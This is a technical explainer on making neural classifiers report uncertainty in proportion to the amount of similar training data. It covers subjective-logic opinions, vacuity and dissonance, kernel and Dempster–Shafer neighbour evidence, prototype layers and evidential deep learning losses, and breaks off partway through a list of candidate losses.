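# Neural classifiers whose confidence reflects how much similar training data they have seen

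## What the classifier should report, and how an opinion expresses it

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or restaurant reviews, into a fixed list of classes. Developers collect labelled examples, called the training data, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the labels. Most neural classifiers output a probability for each class, and users tend to read the largest one as a measure of confidence. But the same probability can come from thousands of similar training examples or from none. In *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) instead required the output to reflect how many similar training examples of each class there were. They expressed that output in terms of subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with uncertain probabilities that Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo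 developed.

### What class probabilities leave out

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that arrives at the last layer gives the input's position in what researchers call feature space, and it is usually there, rather than among raw pixels or words, that they measure how similar two inputs are. The last layer turns the features into K scores, one per class. The softmax function then turns the scores $l_1, \dots, l_K$ into probabilities:

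$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

The division also discards the overall level of the scores, which might have conveyed something about the amount of evidence. If every score rises by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and the probabilities don't change. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) gives the example of the scores 5, 3 and 2 and the scores 0, −2 and −3, which both yield probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

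Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, similarly object that cross-entropy training is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which finds one best-fitting set of probabilities and no spread around it. They illustrated the consequence by rotating a handwritten digit 1 in steps and classifying it with LeNet, an early image network. LeNet classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probability for the wrong answer.

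Correcting such overconfidence is not enough, as an example from Hu and Khan (2021) suggests. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* gives the example of a classifier that has seen only restaurant reviews and must label each new sentence positive or negative. One sentence calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price. Another says that deep learning is data hungry, which has nothing to do with restaurants. An uncorrected network might label the second sentence positive with probability 0.99. A well-calibrated one would give each label a probability of 0.5 for both sentences, even though there is plenty of evidence for each label in the case of the review and none for either in the case of the remark about deep learning. Since the two probabilities sum to one, they contain only one free number, which can record the balance of the evidence or its amount, but not both.

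### Four test points

Kaplan and his co-authors were concerned with decision support in settings where training data are scarce and surprises are common, such as an outbreak of a tropical disease in a polar region, or a known group appearing at a kind of event where nobody has seen it before. They argued that in such settings a learning method should "express confidence based upon the amount of training data of each class", counting only data similar to the input. A companion abstract, *Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making* (Kaplan, Cho and colleagues, 2018), says that uncertainty should be low when the training data represent the input well and high when they do not. This requirement is looser than the longer paper's because it does not specify the amount of data for each class.

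A drawing in that paper fixes the meaning. It shows a hypothetical feature space containing training examples of two classes, crosses and circles, and four test inputs:

- Point 1 lies among many crosses. Belief in "cross" should be high and uncertainty low.
- Point 2 lies among many circles. Belief in "circle" should be high and uncertainty low.
- Point 3, the boundary point, lies near large and equal numbers of both. Belief should be around 0.5 for each class, and uncertainty should again be low.
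- Point 4, the remote point, lies far from all the training data. Both beliefs should be small and uncertainty high.

Here, "uncertain" means only that relevant examples are scarce. The boundary point is not uncertain in this sense, because it has enough relevant examples, although their labels conflict. Most people would still call it uncertain, since anyone guessing its label would be wrong about half the time.

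Kaplan and colleagues also named three difficulties. The first is deciding how distance in feature space turns into evidence for a class. An example twice as far away might count for half as much, a tenth as much, or nothing. The second is finding a feature space in which distance reflects relevant similarity. The raw data are unlikely to provide one, because they are full of noise, irrelevant dimensions and variations that don't affect the class. The third is that the classifier has to produce its answer from its parameters, without keeping the whole training set. If storage were unlimited and the first two difficulties were solved, counting neighbours would meet the goal almost by definition. Training a network to output the evidence itself is attractive because it avoids the need for the stored data.

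### From counts to an opinion

Suppose that the counts are available. A rule is still needed to turn thirty crosses and no circles into a belief and an uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues start from an easier problem than classification: repeated observation of a single random variable. Picture an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and suppose that before the first draw every list of proportions is equally plausible. After $n_k$ draws of each colour k, putting the ball back each time, Bayes' rule gives a Dirichlet distribution over the proportions:

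$$D(\mathbf{p}\,|\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}) = \frac{p_1^{\alpha_1 - 1}\, p_2^{\alpha_2 - 1} \cdots p_K^{\alpha_K - 1}}{B(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}, \qquad \alpha_k = n_k + 1$$

This is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, and $B(\boldsymbol{\alpha})$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. When all the parameters equal one, the density is flat. When one of them grows, the density concentrates where that class has a probability near one. When they all grow together, it concentrates where all classes have nearly equal probabilities.

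For a classifier, evidence $e_k \geq 0$ takes the place of the count, and need not be a whole number. The parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and their sum S, the Dirichlet strength, is the total evidence plus K. Sensoy and colleagues compute from these the belief in each class, the uncertainty mass and the expected probability:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}$$

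An opinion consists of the K beliefs and the uncertainty mass, which are non-negative and sum to one. The expected probability of each class is its belief plus an equal share of the uncertainty mass, $\hat{p}_k = b_k + u/K$. Different opinions can give the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone do not determine the opinion.

With thirty neighbours of a class standing in for "many", the four test points come out as follows.

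| Point | Nearby crosses, circles | Dirichlet parameters | Beliefs | Uncertainty mass | Expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, among crosses | 30, 0 | 31, 1 | 0.9375, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| 2, among circles | 0, 30 | 1, 31 | 0, 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.03, 0.97 |
| 3, boundary | 30, 30 | 31, 31 | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, remote | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

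The boundary point and the remote point have the same expected probabilities, but their uncertainty masses are about as far apart as they can be. The boundary point has the lowest uncertainty mass of the four points because it has sixty neighbours, while points 1 and 2 have thirty each.

The variance of the Dirichlet distribution for class k is $\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)/(S+1)$, which depends on both the amount of evidence and its balance between classes. The standard deviation is 0.29 at the remote point, 0.063 at the boundary point and 0.030 at point 1, so point 1 has a narrower distribution than the boundary point even though it has half as many examples behind it. The uncertainty mass depends only on the total amount of evidence, which makes it the better match for the 2018 goal.

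Applying the urn example to a classifier assumes that nearby examples can stand in for repeated draws. Draws from one urn share the same proportions, whereas hardly any two photographs are the same input. The assumption is harmless at points 1 and 2. But near a sharp boundary, with thirty crosses just to one side and thirty circles just to the other, pooling all sixty makes the label look like a coin toss even though it may be quite predictable.

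### Telling conflict from absence

Uncertainty mass singles out the remote point but hardly separates the boundary point from points 1 and 2. The difference lies in how the belief divides between the classes. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, proposed a single number for this, the dissonance of an opinion:

$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_{i} b_i \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j \,\mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_i)}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j}, \qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_i) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_i|}{b_j + b_i}$$

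The balance Bal between two beliefs is 1 when they are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. For each class, the formula averages the balance with every other class, weighted by the other classes' beliefs. It then multiplies each average by the class's own belief and adds the results. Take three classes with beliefs 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15 and an uncertainty mass of 0.1. The leading class has an average balance of 0.4 and each of the others 0.52, so the dissonance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.15 × 0.52, or about 0.40. If the beliefs were 0.3 each, the dissonance would be 0.9.

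With two classes, the expression simplifies to twice the smaller belief, which is 60/62 (about 0.97) at the boundary point and zero at the other three points.

The general formula divides zero by zero for classes with no belief, so software that uses it needs a rule for that case. The definition by Jøsang and colleagues sets the fraction to one. Taken literally, this would give point 1 a dissonance of 0.94 before their rescaling step, the opposite of what the measure is meant to show. Later users changed the rule. Hu and Khan set the balance to zero whenever either belief is zero, which agrees with the zeros given here for points 1 and 2.

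Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* that dissonance and the uncertainty mass, which they and many others call vacuity, never sum to more than one. With no evidence, vacuity is one and dissonance is zero. As equal evidence accumulates for every class, vacuity approaches zero and dissonance approaches one. Entropy, the usual measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, is at its maximum in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

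Between the extremes, an input can have both uncertainty mass and dissonance. For example, an input with just one neighbour from each class has beliefs of 0.25 and 0.25, an uncertainty mass of 0.5 because it has only two neighbours, and a dissonance of 0.5 because those neighbours conflict.

### How much evidence counts as enough

Under the formula u = K/S, the evidence needed to reach a given uncertainty mass grows in proportion to the number of classes. Solving for the total evidence gives K(1 − u)/u, so an uncertainty mass of 0.1 requires evidence of nine times the number of classes, which is 18 with two classes, 90 with ten and 9,000 with a thousand.

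Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example in which one class has a belief of 0.8 and the uncertainty mass is 0.2. The strength is then 10/0.2 = 50 and the evidence is 40. The same evidence would leave an uncertainty mass of 0.05 in a two-class problem and 0.96 in a thousand-class problem. With a training set of a thousand examples of each of a thousand classes, even an input so typical that every example of its class counts as a neighbour has an uncertainty mass of 0.5. A threshold on the uncertainty mass therefore means something quite different when the number of classes changes.

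The K in the formula comes from adding one to every parameter, and subjective logic does not insist on that. Jøsang's general form has two further ingredients. Each class has a base rate $a_k$, the probability that it would have in the absence of evidence, and the base rates sum to one. A prior weight W determines how strongly they count:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{E + W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{E + W}, \qquad \hat{p}_k = b_k + a_k u$$

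where E is the total evidence. Equal base rates and W = K bring back the earlier formulas.

Base rates matter most when evidence is scarce. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, gives an example in which a belief of 0.4, an uncertainty mass of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 produce an expected probability of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. Similarly, a physician who knows nothing about a new patient should take the initial probability of a particular infection from background statistics, which put it far below one half. For a classifier, base rates determine the probabilities it should output at the remote point, but they don't change the uncertainty mass there, which remains one.

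The prior weight W is more contentious. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) describes W = K as a default value in subjective logic, as do Hu and Khan. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) requires only that W be positive when it states the general mapping. Jøsang uses W = 2 for two outcomes, which is the same as W = K in that case, but he has argued against W = K when there are many classes. In *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022) consider 100 possible outcomes, one of which has occurred in all 100 observations. The expected probability of that outcome is only about one half with W = 100, compared with 0.98 with W = 2.

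A fixed weight of two has a drawback of its own. With three or more classes and no evidence, every Dirichlet parameter lies below one, so the density is no longer flat and total ignorance no longer treats all lists of probabilities alike. Statisticians often turn to the Jeffreys prior in such disputes, but here it amounts to W = K/2, which is 1,000 when there are 2,000 classes and so runs into the original problem. Jøsang and colleagues instead let the weight start at K and fall towards two as evidence arrives:

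$$W = \frac{K + 2KE}{1 + KE}$$

With a hundred classes, W is 100 before any observation, 2.97 after one and 2.01 after a hundred. Reaching an uncertainty mass of 0.1 therefore requires evidence of about 18.5 even with a thousand classes, close to the 18 needed for two.

Chen and colleagues instead treat W as a setting to tune for each application. At W = 0, the expected probabilities depend only on the proportions of the evidence and not on its amount, much as softmax outputs don't depend on the overall level of the scores. A large W makes the amount dominate. Tuning may well improve a classifier's results, but it makes the uncertainty mass harder to interpret in terms of data, because its size then depends on a number chosen for performance. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well safety-relevant machine-learning components perform, also does not fix W when it builds opinions from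 evidence counts.

The dispute has limited bearing on the 2018 goal. For a fixed number of classes, more evidence always lowers the uncertainty mass under any one rule for W, so the choice of rule doesn't change how inputs rank. Anyone who knows a constant W can also recover the total evidence as W(1 − u)/u. The goal requires the evidence to match the training data, and the prior weight only sets how quickly that evidence reduces uncertainty.

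### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, explains that someone who knew the exact probability of each class for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if several classes remained likely.

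By this test, the uncertainty at the boundary point is mainly aleatoric, since sixty neighbours are enough to estimate the probabilities fairly well and they happen to be even. The remote point's uncertainty is epistemic, which is the kind the uncertainty mass is meant to measure.

The division between randomness and ignorance is not entirely firm. Much of the apparent randomness in a coin toss, for example, comes from not knowing the coin's full physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the split often depends on the chosen class of models, because a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. The split also depends on the feature space. With an added measurement that separates crosses from circles, the boundary point may lie well inside one class.

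More evidence does not always reduce dissonance. At the boundary point, having ten times as many neighbours, 300 of each class, raises it from 0.97 to 0.997. In the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, too, dissonance and aleatoric uncertainty approach their maximum together. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022), which Kaplan and Jøsang co-wrote, nevertheless classes both vacuity and dissonance as epistemic because more evidence reduces them, in its view. That classification makes sense only where the conflict has a cause that better information could remove, such as a faulty sensor or a missing feature.

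Zhao and colleagues also compare vacuity with mutual information, the standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is the total entropy minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if one knew the true class probabilities. They conclude that mutual information cannot distinguish the remote case from the conflicting one, because it is low in both. That conclusion is too strong for the counts used here. Total entropy is one bit at both points, but mutual information is 0.28 bits at the remote point and 0.012 bits at the boundary point. The remaining 0.72 bits at the remote point count as aleatoric, although no example there provides evidence about randomness. They come entirely from the assumption that all lists of probabilities are equally plausible.

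Much of the field repeats Kendall and Gal's definition of epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some of it remains however much data comes from the same source, and disappears only with data from a different source. For example, if the source of the training data produces only inputs among the crosses and circles, a million more examples from it will leave the remote point's uncertainty mass at one.

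### Opinions and calibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, of all the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent should belong to the predicted class. Calibration is a property of averages over many inputs, and it doesn't depend on how much data supports the prediction for any one of them. If crosses and circles are equally common, a program that gives each a probability of 0.5 on every input is perfectly calibrated.

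An accurate count of similar training examples can still produce poorly calibrated probabilities. With a thousand classes and W = K, an input whose hundred neighbours all belong to one class has an expected probability of 101/1,100, or 0.09, for that class, though the true probability may be close to one. Similarly, the uncertainty mass of 0.0625 at point 1 means that the total evidence is thirty, not that the chance of error is six per cent.

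An opinion's whole Dirichlet distribution can still be right or wrong about the true probabilities. For reasoning with opinions in general, Kaplan and colleagues propose using simulations to check whether the expected probabilities match the true ones, and whether the uncertainty matches the typical gap between them. For inputs with parameters (31, 31), the true probability of a cross should fall between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95 per cent of cases; for inputs with parameters (1, 1), it should fall between 0.025 and 0.975. These checks need the true probabilities, which a simulation can supply but a collection of photographs usually cannot, because each photograph has only one label. With photographs, we can directly compare the evidence that a classifier outputs with the number of similar examples it was trained on, once someone has defined what counts as similar.

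## Counting neighbours directly

The most direct way to meet the 2018 goal is to keep the whole training set and, for each new input, count the examples near it. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a classifier that stores no data, which this method does not provide, but it shows what a correct answer would look like.

### Kernel evidence

A kernel is a function that gives each stored example a weight that falls with its distance from the input. Adding up the weights of each class's examples gives that class's evidence. With the common Gaussian kernel, the evidence for class k at input x is

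$$e_k(x) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \exp\left(-\frac{d(x, x_i)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a stored example, $y_i$ its class and d the distance. The width h sets how quickly the weight falls. An example identical to the input adds one unit of evidence, one at distance h adds 0.61, and one at distance 3h adds 0.01. The Dirichlet parameters are again $e_k + 1$.

Suppose the feature space is a line, with examples of class A at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and of class B at 2.0 and 2.2. The input 0.2 lies in the middle of class A, and 1.2 lies in the gap between the classes.

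| Width h | Input | Evidence for A, B | Beliefs in A, B | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.27, 0.00 | 0.39, 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.85, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.96, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.82, 1.33 | 0.35, 0.26 | 0.39 |

At h = 0.5 the results look sensible. Three examples are not many, so the input 0.2 still has an uncertainty mass of 0.41, while the input in the gap has 0.69. Doubling the width to h = 1 lowers the uncertainty mass in the gap to 0.39, almost the same as at 0.2, so the results barely show the gap. At h = 0.1 uncertainty is total in the gap, and even the middle of class A looks poorly covered.

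A developer cannot tell from the five examples which width is right. Predicting each example's label from the other four gives the correct class at all three widths, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. The width sets what counts as "nearby", and the developer has to choose it using something other than the labels, such as knowledge of how far a measurement can drift before it describes a different kind of object.

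Zhao and colleagues used kernel evidence on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. They measure distance as the number of links on the shortest path between two items. They also divide the Gaussian by $h\sqrt{2\pi}$, as in the formula for a normal distribution, so the width h affects both the size of the neighbourhood and how much an example at distance zero adds, which is 0.80 at h = 0.5 and 0.40 at h = 1.

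Fractional counts also weaken the Bayesian argument for the Dirichlet distribution, because that argument assumes whole draws and the kernel counts an example at distance h as 0.61 of one. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023), which likewise spreads labels with a kernel and uses the sums as Dirichlet parameters, describes its model as "not directly derived from a properly Bayesian setup". Kernel evidence is a reasonable convention for counting, but its uncertainty mass has a definite meaning only relative to the chosen kernel.

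### Why the total has to be kept

Older neighbour methods collect the same information but discard part of it. One comparison method in *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (2026), a paper on estimating class probabilities from annotators' labels, adds up the kernel weight for each class and the total weight, then returns only each class's share of the total. On the line above, an input at 10 is 7.8 away from its nearest example, and its total evidence at h = 0.5 is about $10^{-53}$. Nearly all of that evidence belongs to class B, so the method gives B a probability of almost one.

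The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the k closest examples, has the same fault because it always counts k votes, however far those examples are from the input. With k = 2, both neighbours of the input at 10 belong to B, so the vote is unanimous.

Denœux made this objection in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1995). Voting assumes that the k neighbours are all close to the input, which is false where data are sparse. An earlier method gave closer neighbours larger weights, but it always scaled the weights between zero and one, so very dissimilar examples could still dominate. Denœux considered this a serious drawback where the training set might not contain every class, as in medical diagnosis or the recognition of uncooperative military targets.

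### Denœux's rule, step by step

His remedy uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for reasoning with incomplete evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory divides one unit of belief, called mass, among sets of possible answers. Mass on a set supports the claim that the answer is in the set, without favouring any member. In a classifier, mass on a single class corresponds to an opinion's belief in that class, and mass on the set of all classes to its uncertainty mass.

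Denœux (2009) explains the idea in the lecture slides *Theory of Belief functions* using a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness who is drunk 20 per cent of the time says the murderer was a man. This puts a mass of 0.8 on the set of Peter and John, and 0.2 on the set of all three. The 0.2 does not go to Mary alone, because a drunk witness's testimony is no evidence against her.

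Dempster's rule combines two such items of evidence, provided they are independent. It multiplies every mass from one item by every mass from the other and assigns each product to the suspects common to both sets. Suppose a second witness, with reliability 0.6, reports that the murderer was blond, as John and Mary are. John alone receives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the second witness had instead named Mary, no suspect would have fitted both reports, because Mary is not a man. Dempster's rule would then discard the conflicting mass of 0.48 and divide the remaining masses by their total, 0.52, leaving 0.62 on Peter and John together, 0.23 on Mary and 0.15 on all three.

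The nearest-neighbour rule treats each neighbour as a witness whose reliability falls with distance:

1. Find the k stored examples closest to the input.
2. For a neighbour at distance $d_i$, compute the strength $s_i = \alpha \exp(-\gamma d_i^2)$, where α lies between zero and one and γ is positive.
3. Put a mass of $s_i$ on that neighbour's class and leave $1 - s_i$ on the set of all classes.
4. Combine the k results with Dempster's rule.

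Here α is a single number for the strength of a neighbour at distance zero, not a Dirichlet parameter. For two classes the combination has a simple form. Let $r_A$ be the product of $1 - s_i$ over the neighbours of class A, and $r_B$ the same for class B. Then

$$b_A = \frac{(1 - r_A)\, r_B}{C}, \qquad b_B = \frac{(1 - r_B)\, r_A}{C}, \qquad u = \frac{r_A r_B}{C}, \qquad C = r_A + r_B - r_A r_B$$

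Far from all data, every strength approaches zero and both products approach one. The uncertainty mass also approaches one, which is correct for a remote point.

The mass a nearby example receives depends on α and γ, which Denœux originally set by rule of thumb. *A New Evidential K-Nearest Neighbor Rule based on Contextual Discounting* (Denœux, Kanjanatarakul and Sriboonchitta, 2019) describes a later procedure that fits a separate γ for each class by minimising the squared error between predicted probabilities and true labels. This improves classification, but the line example showed that the neighbourhood that best predicts labels need not determine how much data should count as relevant.

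The evidential rule also does not always classify better than a vote. In his slides, Denœux reports a test on 500 brain-wave recordings labelled by five experts, who often disagreed. With nine neighbours and one label per recording, the evidential rule had an error rate of 31 per cent and ordinary voting 30 per cent. The evidential rule's error rate fell to 27 per cent when it used the spread of the experts' labels, which it can represent as mass but a vote among single labels cannot represent.

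### Where the two methods disagree

Kernel evidence and Dempster's rule give the same result for the remote point but different results when there are many neighbours. In the table, we set α to 0.9 and assume that the neighbours are at negligible distance, so each adds one unit of kernel evidence.

| Crosses, circles | Kernel beliefs | Kernel uncertainty mass | Dempster beliefs | Dempster uncertainty mass |
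|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.33, 0 | 0.67 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 30, 0 | 0.94, 0 | 0.06 | 1.00, 0 | $10^{-30}$ |
| 30, 30 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.50, 0.50 | $5 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 31, 30 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.91, 0.09 | $9 \times 10^{-32}$ |

Both methods also give the required opinion at the boundary point, which has thirty neighbours of each class. One additional cross hardly changes the kernel beliefs, but it moves the beliefs from Dempster's rule from an even split to ten to one in favour of crosses. With thirty crosses and twenty circles, Dempster's rule gives the circles a belief of about $10^{-10}$, although two in five of the neighbours are circles.

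The kernel count treats the neighbours as random draws from a population and estimates the proportion of crosses in it, so a 31–30 split gives an estimate of about one half. Dempster's rule treats each neighbour as independent evidence about the class of this one input. Thirty neighbours on each side cancel out, and the one remaining cross determines the result. A smaller α weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With α = 1/3, one extra cross shifts the beliefs to 0.6 and 0.4, and five extra crosses shift them to 0.88 and 0.12.

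When classes conflict, the uncertainty mass also fails to reflect some of the evidence. Thirty crosses with twenty circles leave almost exactly the same uncertainty mass as thirty crosses alone, because the better-supported class determines it. Each neighbour multiplies the uncommitted mass by a fixed factor, so the mass falls geometrically. The kernel's uncertainty mass falls roughly in inverse proportion to the count, so no single α makes the two agree. The kernel count therefore suits the 2018 goal better.

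Denœux's slides also give a version of Dempster's rule that keeps the conflicting mass as a separate number. At the boundary point, that number is close to one, which clearly flags the conflict, but the beliefs in both classes fall almost to zero. When an input is close to several classes, *Evidential classifier for imprecise data based on belief functions* instead assigns it to their union, and reserves total ignorance for outliers.

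### A retrieval method from 2025

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) apply neighbour search to current image networks in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*. They train an ordinary classifier and set aside a collection of labelled images, the evidence set. For each image, the classifier makes many predictions with different units randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The tenth percentile of each class's predicted probabilities becomes the mass on that class, and the remaining mass is left uncommitted.

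For a new image, the system finds the most similar images in the evidence set and combines their masses with Dempster's rule. It marks the classifier's prediction as certain only if the neighbours support the same class and both beliefs exceed a threshold. The neighbours never change the predicted class.

Gharoun and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 60,000 small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The method marked considerably fewer wrong answers as certain than a threshold on entropy did, and its overall performance was similar or better. Using more than a few neighbours changed little. Dempster's rule probably explains part of this, because five neighbours, each with a mass of 0.6 on the same class, leave only 0.01 uncommitted.

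However, the method is a worse count of nearby data than Denœux's original rule. It does not reduce a neighbour's mass with distance, so the closest stored images have their full effect even when none is close. At the remote point, the neighbours could agree strongly, and then only the classifier's own dropout predictions could indicate a problem. The method also derives the masses from the classifier's predictions for the stored images rather than their true labels. The test photographs came from the same collections as the stored ones, so the results cover only mistakes on familiar kinds of image.

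### Memory, search time and many dimensions

Gharoun and colleagues use exact search, which compares the new image with every stored one. The time per query is proportional to the number of stored examples times the number of features. Their evidence set holds 9,000 images, 15 per cent of the photographs, with 256 features each. Storing it takes 2.3 million numbers, or about nine megabytes, and each query needs about 2.3 million multiplications. A million examples with a thousand features each would take about four gigabytes and a billion multiplications per query. This is practical on a server, where a large image network may itself need billions of operations per input, but less so on a small device.

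Approximate search is faster but can miss neighbours. Gharoun and colleagues avoided it because such errors would carry over into the uncertainty estimates. Restricting the search to the k nearest examples also limits the evidence from a count to k. With k = 30, a region with thirty examples looks the same as one with three thousand.

Having many dimensions causes a more basic problem, which faster hardware does not solve. Suppose the data have 256 independent features, each normally distributed with variance one. The squared distance between two random examples averages 512, and 95 per cent of these squared distances fall between about 420 and 600. With a width of 1, an ordinary new input gets practically no evidence from any example. With a width of 16, nearly every example has a weight between 0.31 and 0.44, so the count measures little more than the size of the training set.

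The result can be very misleading at the centre of these data. Almost every example lies about 16 units from the centre, and none lies close to it, while an ordinary input is about 23 units from a typical example. At a width of 16, each example therefore adds about 0.61 to the evidence at the centre but only 0.37 at an ordinary input, so the empty centre looks better covered than any place where data occur. Neighbour counts are more useful on features from a trained network because these usually vary along far fewer independent directions than there are features, so the choice of feature space is important.

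### Doing without the stored data

In 2000 Denœux replaced the stored examples with a small number of prototypes, artificial points in feature space whose positions a training procedure adjusts. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, set out the computation. Prototype i has a position, a maximum strength $\alpha_i$ below one, a scale $\eta_i$, and shares $v_{ij}$ that divide its support among the classes j and sum to one. For an input at distance $d_i$:

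$$s_i = \alpha_i \exp(-\eta_i^2 d_i^2), \qquad m_i(\{j\}) = v_{ij}\, s_i, \qquad m_i(\text{all classes}) = 1 - s_i$$

Dempster's rule then combines the prototypes as it did the neighbours. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can adjust all these quantities to reduce prediction errors. Replacing 50,000 images with 200 prototypes cuts memory and search by a factor of 250.

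Tong and his co-authors replaced the softmax on top of deep image networks with this layer and trained the layer and network together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. It rose from 89.6 to 89.8 per cent with one network and from 93.5 to 93.6 with another, and fell from 99.2 to 99.1 with a third, a vision transformer.

They also tested the networks on images from classes absent from the training data. An input far from every prototype activates none of them, so most of its mass stays uncommitted, and the system can answer with the set of all classes. When the user's tolerance for imprecise answers was set to a moderate level, the prototype networks gave this answer for unfamiliar images but for only a few familiar ones, while the softmax networks did not. At lower tolerance, neither kind of network did well. The prototype networks rejected more handwritten digits than photographs from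 CIFAR-100, whose subjects look more like those in the training set.

Prototypes let the classifier measure an input's distance from the training data, but not how many examples are nearby. A prototype at the centre of three examples and one at the centre of three thousand can have the same strength, because $\alpha_i$ measures how reliably the prototype predicts a class, not how many examples it replaced. An input that coincides with either prototype then has the same uncertainty mass. A developer could record the number of examples each prototype replaced and use it as evidence, but the training procedure does not do so.

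A network can also learn to reproduce the kernel count. Zhao and colleagues compute kernel evidence for each item in a graph, then train their network with a penalty on the difference between its Dirichlet distribution and the kernel's. *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization* (2023) describes the kernel estimate as a teacher, alongside a second network that teaches the class probabilities. On six graph datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that the resulting uncertainty mass was best at detecting items from unfamiliar classes, while dissonance was best at detecting misclassified items.

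The imitation keeps the kernel's width, and it can only be as good as the inputs the network is trained on. A graph contains many unlabelled items, some far from any labelled one, so the training data include low-evidence cases. A collection of labelled photographs contains no points far from labelled ones, and its labels give each image's class but no target for the amount of evidence. Most evidential networks are nevertheless trained on such labels alone.

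## Training a network to output evidence

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one network to output an amount of evidence for each class. It can naturally be read as a way of reaching the 2018 goal, since the network keeps no training data and Kaplan co-wrote the work on both. The training data give a class label for each input but not the right amount of evidence, so whether the network learns sensible amounts depends on which outputs make the training loss small.

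### From scores to evidence

The network is an ordinary classifier with K scores up to its last step. Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax, which would turn the scores into probabilities, with a function that never gives a negative result, and they treat its values as evidence. They used ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. Later versions often use softplus, log(1 + exp(o)) for a score o, or exp(o). The Dirichlet parameters are again the evidence plus one.

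The choice of activation function can greatly change the uncertainty mass. With two classes and scores of 2 and −1, it is 0.50 with ReLU, 0.45 with softplus and 0.20 with the exponential. The output layer does not define what one unit of evidence represents.

### Three candidate losses

A label names one class, while the network outputs a whole Dirichlet distribution, so the loss has to compare the two. Sensoy and colleagues considered three ways of doing this. Write $\alpha_c$ for the parameter of the correct class and S for the Dirichlet strength:

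- Average the probability of the correct class over the Dirichlet distribution, then take minus its logarithm. This gives $\log S - \log \alpha_c$.
- Average the cross-entropy loss itself. This gives $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_c)$, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values.
- Average the squared distance between the class probabilities and the label, written as a one for the correct class and a zero for every other.

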